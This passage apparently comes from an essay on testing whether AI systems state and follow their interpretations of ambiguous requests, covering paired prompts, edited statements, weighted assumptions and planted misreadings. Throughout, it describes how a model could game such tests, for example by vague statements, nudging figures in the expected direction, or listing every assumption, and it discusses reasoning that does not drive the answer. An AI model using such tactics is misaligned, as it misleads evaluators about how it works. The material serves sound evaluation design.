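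The assistant could pass by treating short questions as ambiguous and long ones as clear. To prevent this, the tester can include short clear questions, such as one about the capital of Australia, and long ambiguous ones. Better still, the two requests in a pair can have identical wording but different contexts. For example, if the user has just mentioned moving to Tbilisi, the assistant doesn't need to say which Georgia it assumed.

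A tester can check whether an answer follows from the stated interpretation by hiding the original request, working out the answer from the interpretation alone, and comparing it with the assistant's answer. An assistant that says it will report the median but gives the mean fails. The annotators in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* had an easier task because they saw the request and the answer together and only had to say whether the interpretation fitted.

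The obvious way for a model to cheat is to state its interpretation vaguely, since "a question about typical pay in Georgia" fits almost any figure. To catch this, the tester can give a judge the statement and a list of specific interpretations, and ask which one it matches. The statement fails if the judge can't tell. The list should include interpretations that lead to similar figures, because a judge can match "the country" to a salary in lari without reading closely.

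**Edited statements.** The tester stops the assistant after it writes "taking this as the US state", changes "the US state" to "the country", and lets it continue. If the assistant still gives the figure for the US state, the statement probably wasn't guiding the answer. As a control, the tester should also change the wording without changing the meaning, for instance to "the American state", and check that the figure stays the same.

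Researchers have tested whether models' written reasoning affects their answers by cutting it short, inserting mistakes or rewording it. Young notes that in the Claude models tested, the effect varied considerably from task to task. According to *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024), such studies often found that the answer stayed the same. If editing a stated interpretation leaves the answer unchanged, the model may have settled on the answer earlier, or it may have recognized that the edit contradicted what the user wanted. Testers should therefore edit the reasoning as well if they can, and use requests for which both the original and the edited interpretation are plausible.

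A model could pass by changing its answer in the expected direction without working out the correct one. If the tester changes "mean" to "median", the model might just lower the salary a little, because medians are usually lower. The tester has to check that the new figure is correct for the new interpretation, not just that it changed.

**The assumption that matters most.** For this test, the tester lists the assumptions behind an answer, changes them one at a time, and records how far the answer moves. Each change then needs a weight for how many users might have meant the alternative. The figures in this example are invented:

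| Assumption | Change in the figure under the alternative | Users who meant the alternative | Change × share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median, not mean | 40% | 30% | 12 |
| US state, not country | 85% | 2% | 1.7 |
| 2025, not 2024 | 3% | 50% | 1.5 |

The assistant should mention the median first. Choosing the wrong place would change the figure more, but few of these users meant the country. Multiplying the size of the change by the share of users who meant the other interpretation is crude, since a user may care much more about one large error than about many small ones. Gao and Xiao's trading study shows that researchers can measure the effect of each assumption by having many agents do the same task, but the share of users who meant each interpretation has to come from another source.

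OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as a model that fills routine gaps from context and asks when the answer "could change the outcome". A test of this behaviour would show how often it correctly identifies which gaps to ask about.

An assistant could game the test by stating every assumption, so that the important one is always included. The tester can prevent this by scoring only the first assumption the assistant states. Several people and several other models should list the alternative interpretations, rather than the assistant under test, because a model that doesn't identify counting shares as an option will leave it out and appear to have made no important assumption.

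**Planted misreadings.** The last test uses human participants, as in the trading-volume experiment outlined earlier. It compares how often people detect a planted misreading with and without a statement of the assistant's interpretation.

Measuring a small difference takes many participants. If each person sees one planted misreading, and stating the interpretation raises the share who notice it from 40 to 55 percent, researchers need about 170 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. For a rise from 50 to 55 percent, they need nearly 1,600 in each group. A study with 20 or 30 people could easily miss a benefit large enough to matter.

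A developer could get a good result by planting only blatant misreadings, or by wording the statement so alarmingly that people object to everything. Independent researchers can guard against the first problem by taking the misreadings from real conversations in which users later corrected the assistant. They can add others from interviews with users who didn't correct it, because corrected misreadings alone would leave out the ones that people find hardest to notice. To guard against alarming wording, researchers should show some participants correct interpretations. If people reject 70 percent of the wrong interpretations and 60 percent of the right ones, the statement has made them suspicious without helping them much to tell the two apart.
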